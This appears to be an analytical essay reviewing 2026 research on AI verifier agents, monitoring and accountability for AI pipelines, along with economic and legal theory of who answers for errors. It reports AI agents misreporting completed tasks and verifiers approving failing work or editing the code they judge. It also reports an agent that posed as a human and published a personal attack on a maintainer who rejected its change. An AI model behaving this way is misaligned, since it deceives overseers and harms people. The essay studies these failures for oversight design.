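Many agent teams separate roles only by instruction, so nothing stops a verifier from rewriting the work it is supposed to judge. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses operating-system permissions to keep the roles apart. The planner can read the full requirements but can't touch the files. The executor can edit files and run commands but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. The verifier can read the requirements, the files and the executor's logs, but it can't run anything. After the verifier gives its verdict, a fixed program called the grader tests the work to establish whether it is correct.

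The benchmark has 851 task templates, mostly in software and data work. To test the verifiers, the researchers put three small models into every combination of roles on 25 tasks. The verifiers gave a verdict in 1,083 of the 2,025 runs. They approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grader (384 of 778) and rejected only 6.6% of those that passed.

| Verifier | Failing work approved | Share of all submissions that passed the grader | Share of approved submissions that passed |
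|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 43% | 45% |
| All three | 49.4% | 28% | 43% |

The other 942 runs had no verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never finished. Counting them all as rejections of failing work lowers the false acceptance rate to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). That figure is more useful for a company that releases nothing without explicit approval, although the verifier may never have read some of the work counted as rejected. A company whose software released work after a timeout would release failing work at a higher rate than either figure.

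The grader may have wrongly failed some acceptable work. The false acceptance rate was 38.7% when the researchers counted only those of the 25 tasks that had passed an audit, which included checking that the grader accepts at least one known solution. The same three models also judged 285 runs. Their agreement was 0.74 when they could see the grader's result and 0.07 when they couldn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

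In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score (the share of the grader's checks that the work satisfies) by 5.5 points across 155 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst of the three verifiers, so the result may not apply to better ones. On another set of 90 tasks, removing the verifier raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 25.6% to 27.8%, a difference of two tasks, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of four.

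Kim and colleagues read the 384 false acceptances and found three patterns. Some verifiers, most often Haiku, approved the work without inspecting the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini, repeated the executor's claim to have finished without comparing it with the requirements. Still others tried to edit the code instead of judging it. Enforcing the roles instead of relying on instructions alone cut these attempts from 256 to 72, but the pass rate hardly changed (42.7% with instructions alone, 40.5% with enforcement). A company that looked only at pass rates couldn't tell whether its verifier was checking the work or editing it.

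A verifier's false alarm can do damage. In one task, the executor had fixed a bug in the web framework Django with a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor overcorrected and broke a test that had been passing.

The researchers also ran 40 sessions with 18 people under the same rules.

| Who worked | Sessions | Median time | Median actions | Approved by the verifier | Passed the grader |
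|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 12 | 11 minutes | 6 | (no verdict) | 1 |
| One person with two agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Three people | 11 | 26 minutes | 39 | 11 | 0 |

The human teams may have done a little better than zero, because the researchers could not fully recreate one of the tests when they graded the work later. Half of the teams satisfied at least 83% of the checks, and several missed a pass by a single test. The teams also had mostly hard tasks. Only 4 of 32 survey responses named missed verification as a main cause of failure, but the human verifiers approved every team submission, so the survey more likely shows that people didn't know what they had missed. The paper's use of the survey to contrast these people with the models is therefore misleading.

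### BOBA-Bench: building on mistakes nobody caught

TeamBench ends with the verdict, but in a working pipeline the next job starts from the approved code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens then, using 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests made from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through the chains. Each request began a new conversation and used whatever code the previous one had left. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

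On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of chains. They completed 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier feature along the way. Compounding nearly explains the 39%, since a 95% success rate over 20 requests gives 36% (0.95²⁰).

However, the failures were correlated, whereas the reliability formula assumes they are independent. After one undetected mistake, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often, partly because the requests that followed a mistake were harder. When three of the models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' correct code, the gap was between 9 and 19 points. Who had written the code mattered much less. If the earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on agent-written code as on human-written code.

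The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the results barely helped to identify the bad ones. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misreads a request can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests.

Having a second agent review the code didn't solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and let the reviewers write and run their own tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Those three accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models', which fits the earlier evidence that related models' errors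 overlap.

The 53% figure may understate how well these models review ordinary code. An agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so the obvious mistakes were probably gone. Some hidden tests were also stricter than the written request or conflicted with it, and a reviewer can't fairly reject code for breaking a rule that isn't in the request. A model that re-ran doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the tests.

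In another experiment, an agent that left a hidden test failing was told that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code before the next request. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. In a related experiment, agents failed the next request about as rarely after a successful repair as after correct work. But repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points. More specific messages led to more repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its mistakes in one round when told only that verification had failed, and 44.5% when the message named the failing tests.

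The message came from the hidden tests, so this "verifier" caught nearly every error and raised no false alarms, at least by the benchmark's own standard. About four chains in ten still failed, largely because the agents could not find or fix what was wrong.

Cuadron and Gupta also sent false alarms on purpose, which gives a rough value for b. Two OpenAI models damaged correct work in fewer than 2% of cases when the original conversation continued. The agents tested broke something in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases when the repair began in a new conversation. The value of 0.1 in the earlier example is near the top of the measured range. With b at 0.015, the verifier that catches only a fifth of errors would raise ten-step success from 60% to 62% instead of lowering it to 57%. Letting the executor keep its conversation may be an easy way to limit the damage from a poor verifier.

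### What a passing check is worth

An agent that works alone verifies its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In each run, the researchers found the first point where the agent had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and ran the official test on it. This let them compare the agent's own conclusion with the test result.

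The agents checked their first solution in more than 99% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when a check passed, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

A pass can be this unreliable even though the agents passed 90% of correct solutions, because most first solutions were wrong. If 30 of 100 solutions are correct, about 27 of those pass, but so do about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so half of the passing solutions are wrong. TeamBench also found that verifiers' approvals were less reliable than their rejections, with 43% of approvals justified compared with 95% of rejections. Yet pipelines usually stop checking after an approval.

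Self-checking still seems worthwhile. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, although some of that gain may come from work the agent would have done anyway. Multiplying the catch rate by the fix rate gives about 0.30, above the 0.19 needed in the ten-step example. The share of detected errors that were repaired varied most between agents, from 24% to 76%, and agents that repaired more also had higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). Language models located the first solutions and classified the checks, so the exact rates depend partly on how well they did this.

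### Semantic laundering

Software can also treat a weakly supported claim as well supported because it has crossed a trusted boundary, such as from one agent to another, even though nobody has added evidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) is named for this problem and gives an example in which an analyst agent concludes that a task should have priority. A validator agent, also a language model, replies that the analysis is correct. The software files this reply as evidence and marks the claim "validated", although neither agent has looked at anything new.

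Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds an observation or a rule of inference that someone has independently established. They therefore distinguish between tools that observe the world, such as database queries and sensors, tools that compute something from existing observations, such as sorting programs, and language models, which generate new statements. Software that stores the output of all three as "tool results" gives a model's guess the same standing as a database record. They argue that a better model can't fix this, because its output is still a generated statement. They propose labeling every result by its source and never counting a model's statement as an observation.

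Agreement among several agents can make the problem worse. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, works through a mathematical model of nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten they all receive the same misleading evidence and are each wrong 90% of the time. Nearly all the unanimous wrong votes come from those cases:

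- Unanimous and wrong: 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9% of all cases
- Unanimous and right: 0.9 × 0.8⁹ = 12.1% of all cases

A unanimous vote is therefore wrong about 24% of the time, twice the error rate of majority votes overall (11.75%). If a company can have a much better verifier check only a quarter of the cases, the error rate falls to 10.0% when it checks the closest votes, 9.4% when it picks cases at random, and 6.7% when it starts with the unanimous votes. But if the misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time instead of 90%, checking the closest votes works best. The votes are simulated, so these results show only that checking unanimous votes first can work better.

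Romanchuk and Bondar offer a conceptual argument without experiments, but the TeamBench counts provide a test. Approval by Gemini 3 Flash carried almost no information, since 43% of all its submissions passed the grader and 45% of the approved ones did. That is very close to pure laundering. Approval by GPT-5.4 Mini was more informative, raising the share from 22% to 43%. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that they are concerned with a claim's connection to observations, not with how often a checker is right. But a company deciding whether to release a change has good reason to care how often the checker is right. A verdict can count as evidence when someone has measured the checker's error rates, although work with a 43% chance of being correct should not be labeled "validated".

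Verifiers that run code or consult a new source are harder to judge. Romanchuk and Bondar exempt tools that observe or compute, and the Leni result supports this exemption, because recalculating a spreadsheet produces values that the agent had not seen. But the new values weren't enough by themselves. In a preliminary test, Dastidar had the model that wrote the spreadsheet make the comparison instead of the small specialist, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. The TeamBench verifiers had the full requirements, which the executor lacked, and still approved about half of the failing work.

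Running code can even make a mistaken claim look verified. If an agent misreads a request and writes a test based on that misreading, a pass shows only that the code matches the mistake. This probably explains why passing tests meant so little in the experiments by Cuadron and Gupta. A program that checks mathematical proofs has a similar limit, because it can confirm only the statement it was given. In the dental example, a test with two copies of one patient's record would pass whether or not the script also merged a mother with her son. Running the script on a copy of the real database and listing merged records with different birth dates would be a much better test, because it could show that the rule was wrong. Labelling results by the kind of tool that produced them would not distinguish these two tests.

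### Where teams help

Across the 155 TeamBench tasks, full teams scored only 0.5 points higher than a single agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Teams gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest and 8.8 on the next fifth, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on the rest. This is roughly what the reliability formula predicts, since a good executor leaves the other agents fewer errors to catch and more correct work to damage.

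However, sorting tasks by the single agent's score exaggerates the pattern, because the lowest and highest fifths will include some tasks on which that agent was unlucky or lucky. Even a second attempt by the same agent would tend to score higher on the lowest fifth and lower on the highest.

Teamwork doesn't explain some of the largest gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of 90 tasks alone with the full requirements and 27.8% in a team, but a single Sonnet agent without access to the full requirements also passed 27.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did better alone with less information than they did in a team. These models didn't need a planner and a verifier to overcome whatever held them back when they worked alone with the full requirements.

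The evidence is better for teams in which one member has something the others lack. In five tasks, Kim and colleagues gave the planner an analysis tool, such as a scanner for security flaws or vulnerable software packages. Teams of Gemini models did better on all five tasks with the tool, averaging 60.6% compared with 44.9% without it. In another task, a program written in several languages would not build, and only the requirements stated which of three file layouts was correct. A single agent with full access spent most of its time on the wrong part and scored 45%. The team scored 100% because the planner relayed the correct layout and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build.

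A specialised checker may help even without an outside source. Leni uses a small model trained to split a question into separate claims and reject any that look invented. In Dastidar's tests, Leni rejected the false premise in 98 of 100 questions built around made-up facts, compared with 91 for its underlying model alone. When that general model did the checking, the score fell by 4 to 5 points. Leni refused none of 100 legitimate expert questions. Other language models graded the answers to the trick questions, so part of the apparent gain could come from grading errors.

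## Why a model cannot hold the accountable position

The dental company could ask the model that approved the script why several thousand patient records disappeared, and would get a reply, perhaps with an apology. The clinics would then have an explanation of some kind, but they could hold the model to account only if it could do what the accountable position requires.

### What the position demands

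Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain itself, take questions and face possible consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents*, drawing on work about public services, lists four remedies that can follow: redress (correcting the error or reaching the intended result another way), sanctions, compensation, and a guarantee that the error won't be repeated. Together, the definition and remedies imply five demands on whoever holds the accountable position. The holder must be able to give a true account of its conduct, still be the same party when questioned, have something to lose, be able to compensate the people it harmed, and have the authority to change course.

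Present-day models can't be relied on for a true account of what they did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents that had email accounts, file access and lasting memory. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A checker may also leave no record of its reasons. Auto mode's classifier approves most actions with a one-word verdict and no reasoning, so nobody can later look up why. If the company asks the model a week later, the model generates a new explanation from whatever logs the company supplies, and that explanation may not match what produced the verdict. People invent reasons for past decisions too, and a complete log may be better evidence than an honest witness, but somebody has to vouch for the log.

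The difficulty of treating a model as the same party from approval to complaint is a smaller obstacle to accountability than it seems. A vendor may replace the model in that time, many copies run at once under one name, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could rewrite their own instructions and memory. However, a company remains the same legal party even after every employee has left, because the law attaches its old debts to its registered name. A register of model versions could do something similar.

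A deployed checker has nothing to lose. It earns no wages, and its parameters don't change when it approves a bad script. A warning in its prompt, such as "you will be replaced if you miss a fault", might make it more careful, and a company could test this by measuring false acceptance with and without the warning. But the warning would work equally well if nobody meant to carry it out. A checker that starts every session afresh never learns, as people do, that a threat was empty, so the warning is just another instruction to it. A future model with lasting memory and stable goals might be different.

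A checker also cannot compensate anyone, because it owns nothing. A junior engineer couldn't pay for a lost database either, so the clinics would seek the money from the employer. The employer could also pay for a model's errors, but the employer would then answer for that part of the harm.

The RACI matrix, a planning tool for business managers, separates the people responsible for doing a task from the one person accountable for it. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents*, the accountable person is the one with yes-or-no authority over the activity. The release model could block one script, but it couldn't make the company keep backups longer or decide that a person must approve deletions. Agents that can edit their own instructions have more power to change what they do, but each edit makes it harder to say that the same agent is answering for the result.

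Better engineering might therefore make a model's accounts more accurate, a register could give it a lasting identity, an owner could put up money, and a company could delegate authority to it. Of the five requirements, giving the model something to lose is the hardest to meet from outside.

### Retraining and withdrawal

The vendor could retrain the reviewing model to catch scripts that merge relatives' records, or the dental company could stop using the model. Either step would make a repeat less likely without restoring a record or paying a clinic. Of the four remedies, both therefore come closest to a guarantee of non-repetition, though either could look like a punishment.

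Retraining could reasonably be called a sanction. *Designing for Accountable Agents* treats control and learning as the main purposes of accountability, and retraining a model may achieve both more reliably than fining a person does. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say that AI systems cannot learn from sanctions and that better engineering can't change this, because training on penalised errors does change what a model does.

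Bovens observed that people who expect a bad judgment change their behavior in advance, and seeing someone else sanctioned can have the same effect. Retraining a model lacks this effect. It helps only after somebody has found the error, and it works just as well on a model that had no expectation of it. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction, since penalties during training shape how the model acts later, but that process is usually over by the time the model is reviewing scripts for a dental company.

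Withdrawing a model can punish the vendor, which loses a customer and then has a reason to test its next reviewer more thoroughly before selling it. Withdrawal also repairs the pipeline, but it doesn't punish the model.

### Who monitors the monitor

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered a version of this problem in which people lift cargo together. Nobody can tell from the result how hard each one worked, so each has a reason to slack. The team can hire a monitor, but the monitor may slack as well. Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to let the monitor keep whatever remains after paying everyone else, so that careless monitoring costs the monitor money.

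Giving a model the leftover profit would achieve nothing, but giving it to the company that supplies the model could work. For example, the company could sell checking for a fixed fee and pay for every harmful change its checker passed. The company's profit would then depend on how well the checker worked.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked whether every guard needs another guard, without end. He thought not, because three guards can stand in a circle, each watching the next, provided that watching actually keeps the watched guard truthful. Three checkers in such a circle could catch a fault that only one of them had, but not one that all three shared, such as the assumption about surnames and phone numbers.

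Hurwicz also pointed out that some rules need no human guard. His example was a parking lot with a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. TeamBench similarly used operating-system permissions to stop verifiers from editing the work they were judging. These permissions work on a model as well as on a person because they don't depend on motivation.

Hurwicz's other solutions do depend on it. In one example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials arranged a sting. He thought the officials probably acted out of self-interest, since the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can also end the regress, because they suffer under corrupt officials and can remove them. Like the voters, the clinics bear the loss and can take their business elsewhere, but they can act in time only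 if they know how the company checks its changes.

Hurwicz allowed for one more kind of guardian, the "intervenor", whose own standards rule out corruption and who has the power or standing to influence others. A well-trained model might suit this role in some ways, since it takes no bribes and doesn't get tired. But someone would still have to establish that the model was honest, and honesty would not have corrected the reviewing model's mistake about surnames.

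*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposed a contract that gives a monitor a reason to check even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The organisation occasionally and secretly tells a worker to break a rule, and it pays the monitor for reporting the violation. Airports test their screeners in a similar way.

In a simplified version, suppose a proper check costs the monitor $5 of effort and one job in 100 contains a planted violation. A monitor who checks every job spends $500 for each planted violation found, so the reward for finding one must exceed $500. False reports must also be penalised, or the monitor could report every job without checking. If the most the monitor could gain or lose were $50, the organisation would have to plant violations in more than one job in ten. If the monitor had nothing at stake, no number of planted violations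 would make checking worthwhile. With large enough rewards, the violations can be very rare, so nearly all the work is genuine.

Planted violations are useful with models mainly as a measurement. Anthropic used 1,053 planted commands to measure how often auto mode missed danger, but the test gave auto mode no incentive to improve. The incentive has to fall on a company whose earnings depend on the result. The measurement can also be misleading if the checker responds differently to planted faults and real ones.

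Most of this theory assumes a monitor who could do the job properly but would rather not. Checkers often fail because they hold a mistaken belief or lack information, and payment would not fix that directly. Payments can still influence the people who choose the checker, decide what it sees, and replace it when it fails.

### Parties that cannot pay

Even a party that cares about money may take too few precautions if it has too little to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay the full amount a court finds they owe. Both individuals and firms can be judgment proof.

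Suppose that testing release checks on a copy of the live database costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 5% to 1%. The test is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents $80,000 of expected harm. A party that must pay for any harm, but can't pay more than it owns, faces these costs:

| What the party owns | Expected yearly cost without the test | Expected yearly cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
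|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million or more | $100,000 | $40,000 | Test |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 | Skip the test |
| Nothing | $0 | $20,000 | Skip the test |

In this example, any party with less than $500,000 saves money by skipping the test. Shavell (2005) adds that such parties also engage in the harmful activity too often, because they don't face its full expected cost. A small software company may therefore automate its releases even when the expected harm exceeds the benefit. A model with no assets would be the extreme case if the law made it the only defendant, because its owner could then run any risk at the victims' expense.

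Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating defendants who can't pay from those whom nobody can find. The two problems need different solutions. If victims identify only one careless operator in four, quadruple damages restore the expected payment, but higher damages have no effect on an operator who has already lost everything.

### Many hands, and arrangements with nobody to hold to account

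A pipeline contains more candidates for the accountable position than a single checker does, which can make it harder to find the right one. Nguyen and colleagues divide the problem of many hands into four parts. Responsibility can spread within an organisation, as it did in the dental company, or between organisations, such as that company and its AI vendor. Agents can start further agents, so the list of contributors keeps changing. A dominant supplier can also set terms that protect it from the rules others must follow.

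The claim that some arrangements can't produce accountability, however hard anyone tries, rests on the idea that being accountable is a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. Giving a good explanation isn't enough to make someone accountable, just as having expertise isn't enough to make someone a director.

Their main example is an agent that ran on OpenClaw. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library, and when a maintainer rejected the change, it wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had been posing as a human programmer on several sites, and for over a week nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology and immediately went on submitting changes to other projects.

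The missing operator was one of 17 conditions, out of 20, that Nguyen and colleagues detected in OpenClaw. Hundreds of people had contributed to the software, and no designated person owned the result. Its licence disclaimed liability, and nobody had a central switch to turn the agents off. The three conditions they did not detect were users' deference to the machine, public claims that the system was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure to put profit first. They chose an unusually autonomous system, so a high count was likely.

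The count also makes the case look more hopeless than it was. At least three of the questions are about the AI itself: whether it has legal personhood, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Nearly any AI product would fail those, including one whose owner answered every complaint. The maintainer lacked the operator's name. A rule requiring operators to register their agents could have provided it on the first day, if the operator had complied.

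Nguyen and colleagues accept much of this. They place the conditions on a scale. At the easy end, a company can solve the problem by assigning clear responsibilities. Further along, someone has to change the law or the commercial incentives, and the people who benefit from the current arrangement may resist. At the far end, no candidate has the necessary capacities, which they say is true when the only candidate is an AI system. For these cases, they suggest holding people liable regardless of fault or restricting where companies may use the system. That is sensible advice, but it also means that governments can do something even in the hardest cases.

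### An impossibility theorem, and whether it binds the law

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument that some groups of people and AI agents have no legitimate way to divide responsibility. A division gives each member a share of responsibility for a type of outcome. They require it to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
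- **Foreseeability:** a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only when the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one AI agent, each influencing the other directly or through others. Each AI agent must combine following human wishes with acting on its own private information. The influences around the loop must settle into a stable result, and members must be able to foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it.

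An agent's compound autonomy is the product of two fractions: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the group's mixed loops, and n the number of members in the smallest such loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of that loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − A. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can exceed 1 − A either, so all the shares together come to at most:

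n(1 − A)

Completeness requires this to be at least 1, and attributability prevents anyone outside the loop from taking up the remainder. A complete division is therefore impossible when A exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three, and 0.9 for ten. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

Their worked examples use invented figures. These three have loops of three members:

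| System | Lowest compound autonomy | Most responsibility the loop can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 0.175 | 248% |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 114% |
| The trading system with more autonomy | 0.700 | 90% |

Only the last crosses the threshold, leaving 10% of the responsibility with nobody. In another example, officials review what AI systems produce but send nothing back, so there is no loop and the group is exempt. The dental pipeline is also exempt because, although its coding agent and reviewer influence each other, the engineer gives one instruction and takes no further part. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran 3,000 simulated groups. The simulations confirmed their calculations but, as they acknowledge, don't show that the model describes real systems.

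The proof has a gap where it moves from unpredictable actions to unforeseeable outcomes. Suppose a coding agent in such a loop follows the engineer's wishes 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten scripts at random, nine of which destroy records. The engineer can't predict which script it will pick, but can foresee a loss of records with a probability of at least 72%. At a compound autonomy of 0.8, the theorem would limit this probability to 20%. The proof uses a limit on how much a member's information can improve on the outcome's ordinary probability as if it were a limit on the probability itself.

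The foreseeability axiom is also too strict for ordinary accidents. If a driver runs a red light knowing that there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the axiom limits the driver's share to 5% and leaves the other 95% with nobody, even though the case involves neither AI nor a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but their argument assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%, which they often don't for rare harms.

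The calculation may leave out the people most likely to answer for a system. The proof gives no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop, on the ground that outsiders can't affect the outcome while the loop's rules stay fixed. But a director who bought the system and set its permissions could have chosen different rules. The theorem also implies that adding members to the smallest loop makes responsibility easier to assign, because each new member can hold another share, whereas the problem of many hands suggests that adding members makes it harder.

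Strict liability removes the conflict because it makes a party answer for the harm its activity causes, whether or not the party was careless. The foreseeability axiom then no longer limits the party's share, so one company's share could be 100%. Joint and several liability also avoids the conflict, by letting a victim recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties and leaving them to settle their shares afterwards. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for the distributed accountability they think highly autonomous systems need. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if the law requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

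So even if someone repaired the proof, the theorem would show only that assigning all the responsibility conflicts with limiting each member's share to what that member could foresee. It would not show that nobody can answer for such systems. Some people will think it unfair to make a company pay for harm it couldn't foresee. The usual reply is that the company chose to run the system, profits from it, and can include the risk in its prices, which the clinics' patients can't do.

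### Accountable agents, legal persons and bonds

*Designing for Accountable Agents* gives the best case for letting agents take part in accountability. In its fictional earthquake scenario, a delivery robot arrives hours late and a human operator asks why. The robot gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. When the operator asks why it didn't request a new map, it cites a rule that allows this only if the current map is at least a day old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies. This is a real exchange of reasons, and it lets the operator fix a rule that a simple error report might never have revealed.

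The same story also shows who is held accountable. The operator had told the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they could fly more often, and several later stopped working. A supervisor traced the failure to the operator, who had not consulted a maintenance technician. The robots supplied information, but people chose the remedies and answered for the bad ones. A dental company could use agents this way, with the reviewing model explaining its approval to an engineer who has to explain the release to the clinics.

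The paper also argues that rational agents would put more effort into goals they are accountable for, to avoid sanctions. That would follow for an agent designed to avoid sanctions. But its designer would decide what the agent avoids and how strongly, and could change both, so someone would need to hold the designer accountable for those choices.

Legal personhood is a more ambitious proposal. Nguyen and colleagues cite Banteka and Turner as supporting direct legal liability for AI systems, but reject the idea partly because such systems can't feel punishment or remorse. That objection would also rule out corporate liability, since a company can't feel remorse either. Companies own property, sign contracts, pay damages and continue after their staff leave. If the law gave an AI system a registered name and a bank account, victims would know whom to sue and might be paid without working out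 which of many contributors was at fault.

Companies respond to fines, however, because people behind them lose money or their jobs. An AI person would also need somebody behind it with something to lose, or a fine would only move money out of an account. Personhood could also limit the owner's liability. An owner could give the AI person $10,000, let it run releases for hundreds of clinics, and leave the victims to share whatever remained. Personhood would be an improvement only if the law also required the AI person to hold enough assets to compensate victims, and whoever supplied those assets would have the interest in avoiding losses that the model lacks.

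A posted bond or insurance could supply the money without making the model a person. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compares the two in general terms. Requiring assets makes parties face more of the harm they could cause, but it may exclude some worthwhile activity by parties with little money. Requiring insurance tends to make parties more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't.

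Checkers may be well suited to insurance, because an insurer can plant faults and measure how many a checker misses. Suppose a company's generator writes ten harmful changes a year, and each one that reaches customers costs $100,000. The expected annual loss is $200,000 with a checker that misses 20% of them, and $100,000 with one that misses 10%. An insurer that measured both checkers could charge a company using the second about half as much. If it charged everyone the same, no company would save on premiums by buying the better checker.

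Shared errors also make insurance difficult. Insurers rely on claims being mostly independent, but hundreds of customers might use the same checker and file claims for the same mistake in the same week. An insurer would have to hold more capital or limit how many customers could depend on one model.

### Whether missing accountability causes errors

A checker's verdict on a particular script doesn't depend on who would answer for it. The same reviewing model with the same prompt would presumably have approved the dental script even if a director had promised to explain every loss to the clinics. In this narrow sense, a lack of accountability doesn't cause errors, though it does leave them unrepaired.

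People choose the model and the prompt, though, and decide how long to keep backups. Shavell's analysis predicts that they will spend too little on such things if they won't bear the cost of failure. Missing accountability could then cause errors indirectly, through worse checkers, fewer tests, and rules that nobody has a reason to change after the first complaint. But accountability may not always reduce errors. *Designing for Accountable Agents* cites March and Olsen's warning that people who expect to be held to account can become too cautious about change, and Nguyen and colleagues report that heavy sanctions can discourage people from engaging with accountability at all.

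The experiments on judges, monitors and verifiers can't show whether accountability prevents errors or only helps with repair, because they didn't vary who would have to answer for a mistake. A large company could test this by choosing half of its software teams at random and giving each a named person who must explain every harmful release to the affected customers and who has the authority to change the checks. Researchers would then plant faults in both groups' software, some new and some repeats of faults that had already got through and come to light. The accountable teams should pass fewer repeats in either case, but they should pass fewer new faults only if accountability also prevents errors.

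Counting reported incidents instead would be misleading, because accountable teams might report more simply by looking harder, whereas researchers would know how many faults they had planted. They would also have to count the good changes each group blocked, since a nervous team could avoid accepting faults by blocking nearly everything. They would need about 900 planted faults in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in false acceptance from 20% to 15%, and more if faults reviewed by the same team tended to get the same result.

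## What a human reviewer adds, and when the review is empty

A company can make a person accountable by having them approve whatever the models have passed. That person can explain a decision and has something to lose if it goes wrong. But the clinics would also expect the reviewer to stop some of the bad changes, and human reviewers often stop surprisingly few.

### A test of 1,053 reviewers

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode.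 Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and the environment held nothing they could lose. The same people might have refused such a command on their own company's database. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, so they may have concentrated on the coding. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well engineers protect systems they are responsible for, but it shows how little attention people can give a prompt when they have no stake in the answer.

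Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company has a person review whatever the monitor allows, that person can help only by blocking dangerous commands the monitor missed. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5% (the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%). Adding a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

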